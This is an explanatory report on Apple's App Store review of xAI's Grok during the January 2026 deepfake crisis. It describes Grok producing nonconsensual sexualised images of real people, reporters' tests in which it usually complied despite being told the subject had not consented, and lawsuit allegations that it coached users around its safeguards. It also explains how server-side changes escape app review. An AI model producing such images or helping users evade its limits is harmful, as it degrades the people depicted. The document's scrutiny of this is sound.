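Apple's App Review process approves one version of an app, based on how it works at the time of review. This suits apps that behave the same way after approval. Grok can behave differently because xAI's servers make the pictures, and xAI can change what those servers do at any time without asking Apple.

### From submission to decision

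A developer submits a new version of an app through App Store Connect, Apple's website for app makers. Apple requires detailed notes on any new features, and a demo account if the app needs a login. The developer must also switch on any servers the app relies on, so that reviewers can use it as a customer would.

People and AI then examine the submission, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Apple's *App Review*, a guide for developers, says 90% of reviews take less than 24 hours. Apps that are complex or raise new issues can take longer, as can apps that Apple keeps rejecting for the same violation.

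Over 40% of unresolved issues in App Store review involve crashes, placeholder text, missing information and similar faults, which a reviewer can find by trying each part of the app. Testing whether an image generator will undress people is much harder, because users can word the request in many different ways. Apple doesn't explain in its guidelines how reviewers would test for this.

If Apple rejects a submission, it tells the developer which guidelines the submission broke. The developer can discuss the problem with App Review, fix it and resubmit, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board once per rejected submission. If an app is already in the store, Apple won't delay a bug fix because of other violations unless they involve legal or safety issues. Apple lists its rules on objectionable and user-generated content under "Safety", so xAI probably couldn't have used the bug-fix exception to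 get a Grok update through.

Once an app is in the store, Apple depends more on other people to notice problems. Anyone can report an app through an online form, and Apple can then investigate. The guidelines describe no routine retesting of approved apps. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that App Review can only police deceptive behaviour "after the fact". Tsai was writing about apps that hide features from reviewers, but Apple has the same problem when an honest developer's app changes. In the Grok case, too, Apple acted after complaints and news coverage, according to NBC.

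### The rules in January 2026

Apple issued one version of its guidelines in November 2025 and another on 6 February 2026. Its letter to the senators came between the two, so the November version almost certainly applied to Grok.

Rule 1.1 covers objectionable content, including the "just plain creepy" material that the senators mentioned. Its sub-rule 1.1.1 covers mean-spirited content that could humiliate someone, and 1.1.4 covers overtly sexual or pornographic material. All three had the same wording in November and February, and probably still do, because they don't appear in MacRumors' account of the June changes or Apple's list of the October ones.

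Rule 1.2 covers user-generated content. In January it required apps to have four things:

- a way to filter objectionable material "from being posted to the app"
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- the ability to block abusive users
- published contact information

X clearly came under this rule, but it is less clear whether the standalone Grok app did. If someone asked the Grok app for a picture and kept it private, xAI could have argued that the user hadn't posted anything and that Grok, not the user, had made the picture. Rule 1.1 would have been harder to avoid because it applies to an app's content whoever made it.

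Apple doesn't name a rule in the published sentences of its letter. MacRumors links the threat against Grok to rule 1.2, which best fits Apple's demand for a content moderation plan.

The filter is the only one of the four requirements that could stop Grok from making a picture. Reporting tools, blocking and contact details mainly help users who see something offensive in the app.

Apple changed rule 1.2 a week after its letter, but probably not because of Grok. Apple added only "random or anonymous chat" to the rule's list. MacTech's *Apple updates its app review guidelines with expanded list of apps* (2026) makes the change look like a response to the deepfakes because its summary of the expanded list mentions bullying and "objectification apps", but both were already in the November version.

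The June change looks much more like a response to Grok. In the new text, which MacRumors reproduces, Apple tells developers that if it finds content that breaks the rule, it will ask them to remove the content and "provide a plan to improve your compliance". According to NBC, Apple had demanded such a plan from X and xAI in January, so it seems to have written down a procedure it had already used. Apple also added that "egregious or repeated behavior" is grounds for immediate removal.

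The current version of the App Store rules dates from 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, quotes the new wording of rule 1.2, which covers apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share" content. The rule now names "AI content creation apps" and nonconsensual intimate imagery, so xAI could no longer argue that the Grok app falls outside it. Apple calls the change a clarification, which implies that the rule already covered such apps. Apple may have been applying it that way, but in January the rule didn't mention AI.

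Apple could act against Grok because its rules were vague. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, as saying that he wrote the guidelines and kept them "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. Shoemaker adds that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. We don't know whether Apple showed xAI which pictures had failed.

### What happens when Apple rejects an update

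If Apple rejects an update to the Grok app, the existing version stays in the store, where anyone can still download it. People who already have the app don't get the update, but their version works as before. It sends the photograph a user chooses and the instruction they type to xAI's servers, which make the picture and send it back.

Apple had stronger options than this:

| Apple's action | New downloads | Copies already on phones | Did Apple use it on Grok? |
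|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an update | Continue, with the old version | Keep working, without the update | Yes, at least once |
| Warning of removal | Continue | Keep working | Yes |
| Removing the app | Stop | Generally keep working | No |
| Expelling the developer | Stop for all of the developer's apps | Generally keep working | No |

None of these affects Grok's website. In its guidelines, Apple points developers who don't like its rules to "the open internet", which iPhone users can reach through Apple's browser, Safari.

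Rejecting an update puts little pressure on a developer who doesn't need it. If the version already in the store crashes or can't take payments, the developer has to satisfy Apple quickly. A start-up with a fast-changing product may also be under pressure. heise reported that Apple was blocking updates to "vibe coding" apps, in which people make software by describing what they want. But xAI had a working app in the store and could improve Grok's answers and pictures on its own servers, without updating the app.

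The rejection kept xAI from releasing new features that depended on version B, and Musk's companies cared enough about slow reviews to complain about them in their lawsuit against Apple. But rejection is routine. MacRumors reports that Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, more than 2,000 a day.

Rejection may have made things worse for a while. If version B's safeguards were inadequate but better than version A's, rejecting version B left the weaker version in the store. Apple could reply that xAI would have taken approval as a sign that it had done enough. That is a fair answer if the developer returns with a better version within days or weeks, as xAI did, but if the developer never returns, version A stays in the store until Apple removes it.

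### Why the threat of removal was stronger

Removal would have stopped new users from downloading version A. Chatbot companies compete hard for new users, and an iPhone owner who searched the store for Grok would have found its rivals instead. Losing its place in the App Store would have hurt xAI much more than going without one update.

Removal would have had much less effect on people who already had the app, because it could still have connected to xAI's servers. In early 2025, a new US law made Apple remove TikTok from the store. TikTok briefly shut itself down, then worked again for people who still had the app, even though Apple didn't restore it to the store until 13 February.

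An app that has left the store gets less useful over time because it stops receiving updates and people who change phones may not be able to reinstall it. These effects would have taken months to matter much for Grok, while the wave of deepfakes lasted weeks. Users could also have switched to the Grok tab in the X app, which Apple had decided to leave alone.

Expulsion from Apple's developer programme is harsher still, because the developer loses every app it has in the store. To return, the developer can send Apple a written plan for improvements, and Apple may restore the account once it has approved the plan and confirmed the changes.

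Apple does use this threat against makers of AI image apps. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an AI photo editor describes a termination notice dated 25 January 2026, five days before Apple wrote to the senators. The developer had limited the app to adults, removed user-uploaded templates and watermarked every generated picture, and asked how to bring these fixes to the App Review Board's attention. The post gives only the developer's side. There is no sign that Apple threatened xAI with the same penalty.

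### What Apple's approval covered

When Apple approved Grok in January, its reviewers could only have judged the app with xAI's servers as they were running at the time. xAI could have strengthened or weakened its filters the next day without changing the app on people's phones or sending Apple anything.

A change for the worse needn't have been deliberate. xAI might have switched to a newer image model that handled some requests differently, or let some harmful pictures through while fixing a filter that blocked harmless ones. Users could also have found new wording that got past the filters, even if xAI changed nothing.

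Apple's rules put some limits on server-side changes. Rule 2.3.1(a) banned hidden features and required developers to describe "all new features, functionality and product changes" in their notes to reviewers. But developers write those notes when they submit a new version, and a server-side change doesn't require one. It is also unclear whether loosening a filter would count as a product change. Apple could act on such a change only after someone noticed it.

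Even on the day of the test, reviewers could easily have missed a problem. If Grok still fulfilled 1% of requests to undress someone, and each attempt was independent, a reviewer who made 50 such requests would have about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. It would take about 300 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Why did xAI need a new version at all?

Apple's account is odd because it describes the whole dispute in terms of submissions that Apple rejected or approved. If xAI's servers made the pictures, xAI could have stopped most of the deepfakes there, without a new version of the app. Apple doesn't explain this in the published sentences, but there are a few possible reasons.

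Some of the changes may have been in the app itself, such as adding a button for reporting pictures, removing an editing option from a menu or showing users a new warning. Rule 1.2 required a way to report offensive content, so if the Grok app didn't have a good one, xAI may have had to add it in a new version.

Apple may instead have held up an ordinary update until xAI fixed its servers. Companies like xAI update their apps often, and version B might have contained nothing about deepfakes. Apple would have tested Grok when the update arrived, found that it still undressed people and rejected the update. This fits Apple's phrase "the next submissions made by the developers", which doesn't suggest that Apple had asked for special versions.

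Apple may have asked for a new version because it had no other formal way to judge the fix. Its guidelines describe no procedure for approving a change on a developer's servers. A new version would also have given both companies a record of the decision, because App Store Connect keeps a history of submissions and messages.

It seems most likely that xAI changed its servers and Apple used the app's updates as checkpoints, though the 9to5Mac account, which draws on NBC's report, suggests that the first rejected update also contained some changes meant to satisfy Apple. If the safeguards were on the servers, rejecting the update did no harm because users got them anyway, but if they were in version B, the rejection kept them from users.

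### How often does Apple use these powers?

Apple publishes yearly totals. The latest are in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, which covers the year before the dispute over Grok:

| Apple's figures for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Apps removed under rule 1.1.4 (sexual content) | 360 |
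| Apps removed under rule 1.2 (user-generated content) | 241 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after appeal | 423 (1.6% of appeals) |
| Developer accounts terminated | 193,035 |

Apple rejected almost a quarter of submissions, but it rarely removed an app over the kind of content at issue with Grok. The two most relevant rules, which cover sexual content and moderation, account for 601 removals, fewer than one in 250. Nearly all the others were for fraud or under a design rule, and Apple attributes the design removals to a clean-up of outdated apps. Reviewers may have kept most sexual apps out of the store, so the low number of removals doesn't show that Apple was lenient about sexual content.

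Apple says most of the apps involved in appeals had been removed for fraud or illegality, so the low success rate is weak evidence of how an appeal from a company like xAI would have gone. Apple doesn't give a figure for appeals against rejected updates, the kind xAI could have made in January.

Apple has also made the figures sound better than they are. In an October 2026 post on its developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple wrote that it had "prevented over 150K apps with safety issues from reaching customers" in the previous year. The closest figure in the transparency report is 151,159 submissions rejected under the safety rules, but the same app can be rejected several times and still be approved in the end. If that is where Apple got its number, a case like Grok's could count as one or two apps kept from customers, even though customers could download Grok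 the whole time.

Apple's figures on government demands can also leave out apps it removes under informal pressure from officials. Apple reports removing 2,045 apps in 2025 because of government demands, including 39 in the United States, all of which belonged to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Apple removed ICEBlock that October under pressure from federal officials, but evidently didn't count it as a government takedown.

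Apple breaks down removals by rule but rejections only by broad section, so readers can't tell how many submissions it rejected for sexual content. It also doesn't say how many complaints it received about apps or how many people review them. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking Apple for similar numbers about its age ratings, including how many reports of wrong ratings it had received and how many staff worked on the problem.

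European rules require Apple to publish a little more. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers official orders and notices about illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints from developers about restrictions, suspensions and terminations in the year to July 2025. Both periods ended before the wave of Grok deepfakes.

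The transparency report has no figure for warnings, so we can't tell how often Apple threatens to remove an app or how often it follows through. If Apple uses the same format for 2026, its rejections of Grok will appear only as part of a total of around two million, and its threat to remove the app won't appear at all.

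## Did Apple's warning change what Grok does?

xAI restricted Grok more than once in January, and far fewer sexual deepfakes appeared on X afterwards. Apple may have had something to do with that. But the restrictions that Musk's companies announced applied mainly to X, while Apple's threat of removal concerned the standalone Grok app.

### What changed in January, and where

The first restriction came on 9 January, when people without a paid subscription who asked the @Grok account for a picture began getting a notice that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Fortune, 2026). Despite this notice, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that people could still make pictures in the standalone Grok app without subscribing. The tools also worked in the Grok tab inside X, as MacRumors noted.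 On Grok's website they were free and produced very graphic results, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, a running timeline on the news site Futurism.

The argument for a paywall was that X holds paying users' card details and could in theory identify them. The risk of being identified might deter some people, but the paywall didn't stop Grok from undressing people in images.

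On 14 January X announced two stronger measures. The @Grok account would stop editing pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. X would also block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal. The location block covered both the @Grok account and "Grok in X", apparently meaning the tab, according to the wording quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). According to Harrison Dupré's timeline, xAI would also bring in location blocks. The paywall on the @Grok account stayed, according to TechSpot (2026), which also mentioned reports that the new limits were easy to get around.

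| Restriction | @Grok replies on X | Grok tab in X | Grok app | Grok website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January: paying users only | Yes | No | No | No |
| 14 January: no editing real people into revealing clothing | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 14 January: location blocks | Yes | Yes | Apparently planned | Unclear |

X didn't name the places where it would apply the location block or say what counted as illegal. In Britain, for example, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime in January, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February, as Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, explained. A picture that someone made in the Grok app before that date and kept private could have been legal.

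The new measures made little immediate difference outside X. Harrison Dupré cites reports by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that on 15 January Grok's app and website were still producing nude pictures of real people, including in Britain. PBS reported that week that the standalone tool was still making explicit images after X's announcement.

### Who else was putting pressure on xAI?

Apple was one of many organisations pressing Musk's companies that month:

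| Date in January | Pressure | Response from Musk's companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | India gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing; French prosecutors and Malaysia's regulator promise investigations | Musk warns users who make illegal content that they will face consequences |
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X; the European Commission calls the images illegal | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for an explanation; the senators write to Apple and Google | Paywall on the @Grok account |
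| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | |
| 14 | California announces an investigation; 28 organisations write to Apple | Editing ban and location blocks |
| 16 | California orders xAI to stop | |
| 23 | A coalition of state attorneys general writes to xAI | |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation into X | |
| By 30 | Apple rejects Grok, threatens to remove it and later approves it | Unspecified changes to Grok |

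Harrison Dupré's timeline is the main source for the first two weeks of this table, but it lists Malaysia and Indonesia as blocking X, not Grok. Kapoor says they blocked Grok, which is probably right. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* also refers to blocks on Grok, and reports that Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after X's announcement.

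According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom had set X a firm deadline of 9 January. X brought in the paywall that day, but the senators' letter has the same date, so the timing alone could fit a response to either.

It is also hard to tell what prompted the measures X announced on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported California's investigation hours before the announcement, which suggests that the investigation prompted them. However, Kapoor writes that the European Commission had taken note of "additional measures X is taking" before X's statement. X had therefore told the Commission something in advance, and had probably been preparing the measures for more than a few hours.

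X also had a commercial reason not to restrict Grok. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that engagement on X had just been the highest in its history, according to a news article in a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) hearing record. Bier didn't mention the images, and other things may have drawn people to X that week. Still, the high engagement makes it less likely that Musk's companies would have restricted Grok as they did without outside pressure.

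### Can we tell what Apple's warning caused?

Apple's published sentences contain no dates, so we can't tell whether Apple asked for any restriction before xAI made it. Even if Apple asked first, xAI might have made the same change for Ofcom or California.

As a rough guess, Apple probably approved X and threatened to remove Grok in the second half of January. Until 14 January, paying users could still get the @Grok account to undress people in public replies, and Apple could hardly have decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" while that was happening.

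If that is right, the threat came too late to have caused either the paywall or the 14 January measures. Apple's earlier demand for a moderation plan might still have contributed to them.

xAI seems to have added the location block more to satisfy governments than Apple. Blocking the pictures only where they were illegal made sense as a way to satisfy a regulator or get a national block lifted, but it would have been an odd response to Apple, whose rules on sexual and humiliating content don't depend on whether a country has banned deepfakes. Social Media Today also attributes xAI's software change to the threat of regional bans, not to Apple.

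The case for Apple's influence is strongest for the Grok app, which was directly subject to Apple's rules. By contrast, Ofcom said in February that British online safety law didn't let it investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images. The law mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, and someone using the Grok app alone does neither.

But others were also pressing xAI about Grok as a whole. In a letter of 16 January, California asked xAI to confirm within five days what steps it was taking, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A week later, the coalition of attorneys general asked how xAI would make sure that Grok could no longer produce nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM. The coalition also wanted xAI to remove the existing images, act against the users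 who made them and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). An improvement to the Grok app in late January could have been a response to any of these demands.

The App Store lists when each version of an app was released, so a gap in January might show when Apple was delaying Grok's updates. But the list doesn't include rejected versions, and xAI could have strengthened Grok's safeguards on its servers on a different day.

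A comparison between the iPhone app and Grok's website would be more useful. Apple does not control the website, so if the app had become stricter than the website in late January, Apple would be the most likely reason. If both had changed together, Apple might still have been responsible, because xAI could have applied the same filter everywhere. None of the tests below made this comparison systematically.

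Apple probably did get xAI to change something in Grok before approving it, but xAI may already have been planning those changes.

### What people found when they tested Grok

The best test of Grok in the weeks before Apple's letter came from Reuters, which published it on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and Britain submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to make them sexually provocative or humiliating. They told it that the people in the pictures had not consented. The Independent's fuller account gives the results:

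| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45 they said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Across both rounds, Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Its other failures to produce the requested picture included error messages, no response and pictures of somebody else, so some may have been due to luck more than to a safeguard.

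The rate fell between the two rounds, but Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. With samples this small, a drop that large would happen about one time in ten even if Grok had stayed the same, so the test is only weak evidence that Grok improved in late January, when Apple was probably pressing xAI hardest.

Reuters made the second set of requests two or three days before Apple told the senators that it had approved Grok. Apple might have approved it on 29 or 30 January, after a last-minute fix. Otherwise, it had already approved Grok, or was about to, when Grok was still granting two-thirds of these requests. The reporters and Apple may also have been using different versions of Grok. The Independent doesn't specify whether the reporters used the app, the website or the tab in X.

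Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't produce any, so these pictures may not have broken Apple's ban on explicit material. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so xAI can't say that refusing such requests was too difficult.

Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority of the results showed nudity or sexual activity. We don't know how well these conversations represent Grok's users, so the finding doesn't show that most of them used it for sexual images. Some of the images may also have shown invented people.

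A reporter at The Verge tested Grok with his own photographs and wrote that it "readily undresses men", who are also covered by Apple's rule against humiliating people. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that this worked for free in the Grok app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The result on X is awkward for Apple if The Verge ran the test after Apple had approved the X app, but Engadget's account doesn't establish whether it did.

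### What happened after Apple approved Grok?

Grok was still making sexual deepfakes in the spring. In April, on the day it reported on Apple's letter, NBC News also published a review of Grok's output. 9to5Mac's summary says NBC documented dozens of sexualised images of people who had not consented over the previous month. NBC also found that the volume was far below January's. The pictures mostly put women in more revealing clothing, and a small group of users was getting around the restrictions to make them.

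NBC's "dozens" counts only the cases it documented, not all that existed. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from February and March, many more than NBC found but a tiny number compared with January's millions. The two searches differed too much to show whether the problem improved between February and April.

Some users may also have moved from X to the Grok app in January. If so, the number of deepfakes on X would have fallen more than Grok's total output did. The shift may have been small, since much of the appeal on X was humiliating someone in public, but nobody outside xAI has the figures to check.

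Journalists found more failures in June. Social Media Today wrote that Grok still let users make deepfake nudes of almost anyone. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the material was also on Grok's own website. xAI and X didn't answer questions, but the pictures and videos disappeared shortly afterwards, and X took down links to them for breaking its rules. xAI could evidently remove the material once a journalist pointed it out, which suggests that it hadn't been looking very hard for it.

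### What have regulators decided?

Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision in its case against X when it updated its page on the *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. It had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

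Ofcom may have better evidence on whether X improved than anyone else has published. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it planned to test X and the version of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled. The October update doesn't include any results from these tests.

Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was a good early example of a company that "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He didn't say that he meant Grok, and may have been thinking of the commitments on terrorism and hate that X made in May. His remark was not a finding that X had fixed its deepfake problem.

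The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). European law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, and Vergnolle, a researcher, found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three reports so far. The Commission may see it differently. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, too late to have influenced what xAI did in January.

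The EU has fined X €120 million, but not over Grok. The Commission imposed the fine late in 2025 for breaches that included the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February. Unlike Ofcom's, it covers xAI as well as X. It includes whether there were proper safeguards against using people's personal data to make harmful images. The regulator could therefore reach findings about the Grok app that Ofcom can't.

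### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX, which owns X and the company formerly called xAI. They are the first US states to sue over Grok's sexual images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

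The attorneys general allege that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak. Virginia says Musk and colleagues removed standard protections and promoted a "spicy mode" to win users because the chatbot was behind its rivals. Both states also accuse the companies of falsely telling consumers that Grok had strong protections. They want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices, The Record reports.

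The states allege that Grok can still produce these images and even advises users on how to get past its limits. Of their allegations, this one bears most on Apple's approval. If the states prove it, whatever xAI changed in January either didn't last or didn't go far enough. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

SpaceX blames the users who made prohibited content, saying they deliberately broke its terms of service and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX also said that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. On 14 January, X had declared "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity.

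This defence fits some of what NBC found in April, when a small group of users was working around the restrictions. It doesn't fit early January, when a short, blunt request in a public reply often worked. In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the person had not consented and usually got the picture anyway, so a ban in the terms of service is weak evidence of what the software will do.

### Had Grok "substantially improved"?

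The @Grok account on X produced far fewer sexualised pictures after early January, according to every later report, including critical ones. But when Apple wrote that Grok had "substantially improved", it was referring to the standalone app, which it had judged separately from X.

The evidence for the app is much weaker, because nobody published a count of its pictures before or after Apple's approval. In mid-January the app was still making nude images of real people, but xAI may well have curbed this by the end of the month. If so, Apple had some reason for its judgment, since the ban on explicit material is one of its clearest rules. That would also explain why the pictures in NBC's April review mostly involved revealing clothes.

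Even so, Reuters got sexualised pictures from Grok in two-thirds of its attempts just before Apple reported its approval, while three rival chatbots refused every time. Apple may have been right that Grok had improved, because it had been so bad before, but it was still much worse than its main competitors at refusing to make sexual images of people without their consent.

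## Should Apple have removed Grok?

In January, Apple left Grok in the App Store and kept its dealings with xAI private. These were separate choices, though people tend to argue about them as if they were one. Apple could, for example, have left the app up and announced that xAI had a week to fix it.

The answer also depends on the date. In the first days of January, Grok was posting thousands of sexualised pictures an hour on X. By mid-January, X had restricted the @Grok account, but journalists could still get nude pictures of real people from the Grok app. The case for removing X was therefore strongest early in the month, while the case for removing the Grok app lasted longer.

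### The case for removal

Removal stops new downloads, so it matters most for an app that is gaining users. Grok ranked fourth in Apple's App Store on the morning of 9 January, according to NBC News, and still seemed to allow sexual deepfakes. The deepfakes had been in the news all week, and some people were probably installing the app to make their own.

Nobody has published figures, though, on how much of this material came from people who had just installed Grok. If most of it came from existing users, removal would have prevented little directly and would have worked mainly as commercial pressure.

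Apple had also agreed with its critics that both apps broke its rules, which companies usually dispute. That finding alone didn't require removal, since Apple routinely rejects updates without removing the app. But many of those rejections are for minor faults, while people were already using Grok to harm others.

Wrongly removing Grok would also have done less harm than wrongly keeping it. If Apple had removed the app for two weeks and then decided that it had overreacted, xAI would have lost some downloads and subscriptions, and Apple could have restored the app. But a woman can't take back an altered picture of herself once it has spread online. This is a good reason to remove an app first and investigate afterwards, which the senators had suggested as a minimum. Missing two weeks of updates would have been a minor inconvenience for Grok's existing users, and anyone who wanted a new chatbot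 could have downloaded a different one.

A public penalty would also have warned people. Anyone who installed Grok in late January got it from a store that Apple advertises as safe, and had no way of knowing that Apple had found the app in breach of its rules. A penalty would also have shown other developers of AI image apps what Apple expected of them, which Apple didn't write into its guidelines until June. But Apple could have achieved most of this with a public statement, without removing Grok.

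John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, made the best argument for removing Grok openly. In *‘Fuck You, Make Me’ Without Saying the Words* (2026), he argued that Apple and Google should remove X and Grok, explain why, and leave Musk and President Trump to "defend the indefensible" in public and in court. He thought the companies could do this without picking a fight, because they would only be enforcing their own rules.

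Musk could have avoided defending the pictures, though, by blaming the users who asked for them and accusing Apple of shutting out a competitor of its partner OpenAI. His companies were already making that accusation in court. A clear public explanation from Apple would at least have made it harder to believe.

Gruber's model was Disney, which had resisted Trump's demand that it fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The model is imperfect because Disney took Kimmel off the air for several days.

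### The case for a private warning

The main argument for a private warning is that it can get results quickly. A blog post, *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok. Musk Blinked* (2026), argues that Apple's reviewers "quietly did what no lawmaker has managed" when they forced xAI to change its product. The post contrasts this with two years of failure in Congress and 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

That gives Apple too much credit. Regulators in several countries were pressing Musk's companies in the same weeks, and nobody has shown which changes were due to Apple. But the comparison with Congress is reasonable on speed, because Apple can reject an update within a day without a new law or a court's permission.

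A private warning also lets a company back down without the public knowing. This could matter with Musk, who, according to NBC News, has long campaigned against heavy moderation and equated it with "censorship". If Apple had removed Grok, he might have turned the dispute into a fight about free speech and refused to change anything.

Events that month suggest otherwise. X announced its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing only days after Indonesia and Malaysia publicly blocked Grok. The blocks may not have caused the ban, but they evidently didn't make Musk's companies too proud to introduce it.

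Another argument against removal is that it wouldn't have achieved much, because Grok's website and the copies already on people's phones would have kept working. It might even have sent users to the website, where Apple reviews nothing. This is true, but it can't fully defend what Apple did, because if removal was pointless, xAI had no reason to fear it and Apple had no reason to warn of it. Apple evidently thought xAI wanted to stay in the store.

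The free speech argument against removal is much stronger for X than for Grok. People use X to follow the news, argue about politics and reach public officials, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the deepfakes. Removing X would have kept new users from joining them. Nobody needs the standalone Grok app to take part in public debate. Apple judged the two apps separately, so it could have removed Grok and left X alone. But most of the public harm in early January was on X, where the free speech argument is stronger.

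It also makes sense for a company with this much power to use its heaviest penalty last. MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) points out that Apple's control of the store affects what reaches hundreds of millions of iPhone users. It also describes critics who saw the threat itself as selective enforcement or giving in to political pressure. People who think Apple was wrong to remove ICEBlock, the app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, have a particular reason to want Apple to be slow to remove apps.

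But if removal is the last resort, the developer needs to know when Apple will remove the app. The published sentences of Apple's letter contain no deadline. Without one, a company can keep submitting slightly better versions while the app stays in the store.

None of these arguments requires secrecy. Secrecy can make developers franker and protect them from mistaken public accusations. Those are good reasons in many disputes, but they are weaker here because the pictures were public and three senators and 28 organisations had already accused X and Grok by name. A better reason is that more people might have tried to abuse Grok if Apple had announced that its safeguards still didn't work. Apple could have avoided that risk by publishing its findings in February, once it had approved the new version.

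On balance, the secrecy seems harder to defend than leaving the app up for a short time. The best case for removal covers only the Grok app, and only once xAI had submitted an update that Apple considered inadequate. By then, xAI had been told about the problem and had failed to fix it.

### How did Apple treat other apps?

Gruber (2026) asked in January whether Apple and Google enforced their rules rigorously or according to "whims and/or shifting political winds". Past cases give a mixed answer:

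| App | Date | What Apple did | Was it public at the time? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Early 2015 | Threatened removal | No, the press revealed it in 2017 | Uber complied and was never removed |
| Tumblr | November 2018 | Removed it for about a month | Yes, though Tumblr gave the reason only days later | No public warning first |
| Facebook and Instagram | October 2019 | Threatened removal | No, leaked documents revealed it in 2021 | Facebook quickly took down accounts and posts |
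| Parler | January 2021 | Warned it, then removed it until May | Yes | About a day from warning to removal |
| ICEBlock and Red Dot | October 2025 | Removed them | Yes | ICEBlock went on the day the US attorney general demanded it |
| Grok | January 2026 | Rejected an update and threatened removal | No, NBC News revealed it in April | Approved within about a month, never removed |

The most awkward comparison for Apple is Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. Some of its users had called for violence around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 8 January, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. It judged the response inadequate and removed the app the next day. Five years later, Apple asked X and xAI for the same kind of plan, but gave xAI another chance when its changes fell short.

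Parler's case differed from Grok's in some ways. Apple feared more violence before the presidential inauguration on 20 January, so waiting might have led to more deaths. Google had already removed Parler, and Amazon was about to stop hosting it, so Apple wasn't acting alone. Parler also existed to carry its users' posts, while making pictures was one of several things Grok did. These differences could justify giving xAI more than 24 hours, but they don't explain why Parler's warning came with a deadline and Grok's apparently didn't.

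Removing Parler led to a cleaner iPhone app but didn't change the service as a whole. When the app came back in May 2021, it hid some posts that people could still see on Parler's website. If Apple had removed Grok, xAI might have responded the same way, with strict filters in the iPhone app and looser ones on the web.

Tumblr disappeared from Apple's App Store on 16 November 2018. A few days later, Tumblr explained that an audit had found child sexual abuse material that its filters had missed. The app returned in December. By then Tumblr had announced a ban on almost all adult content, though it presented this as a separate decision.

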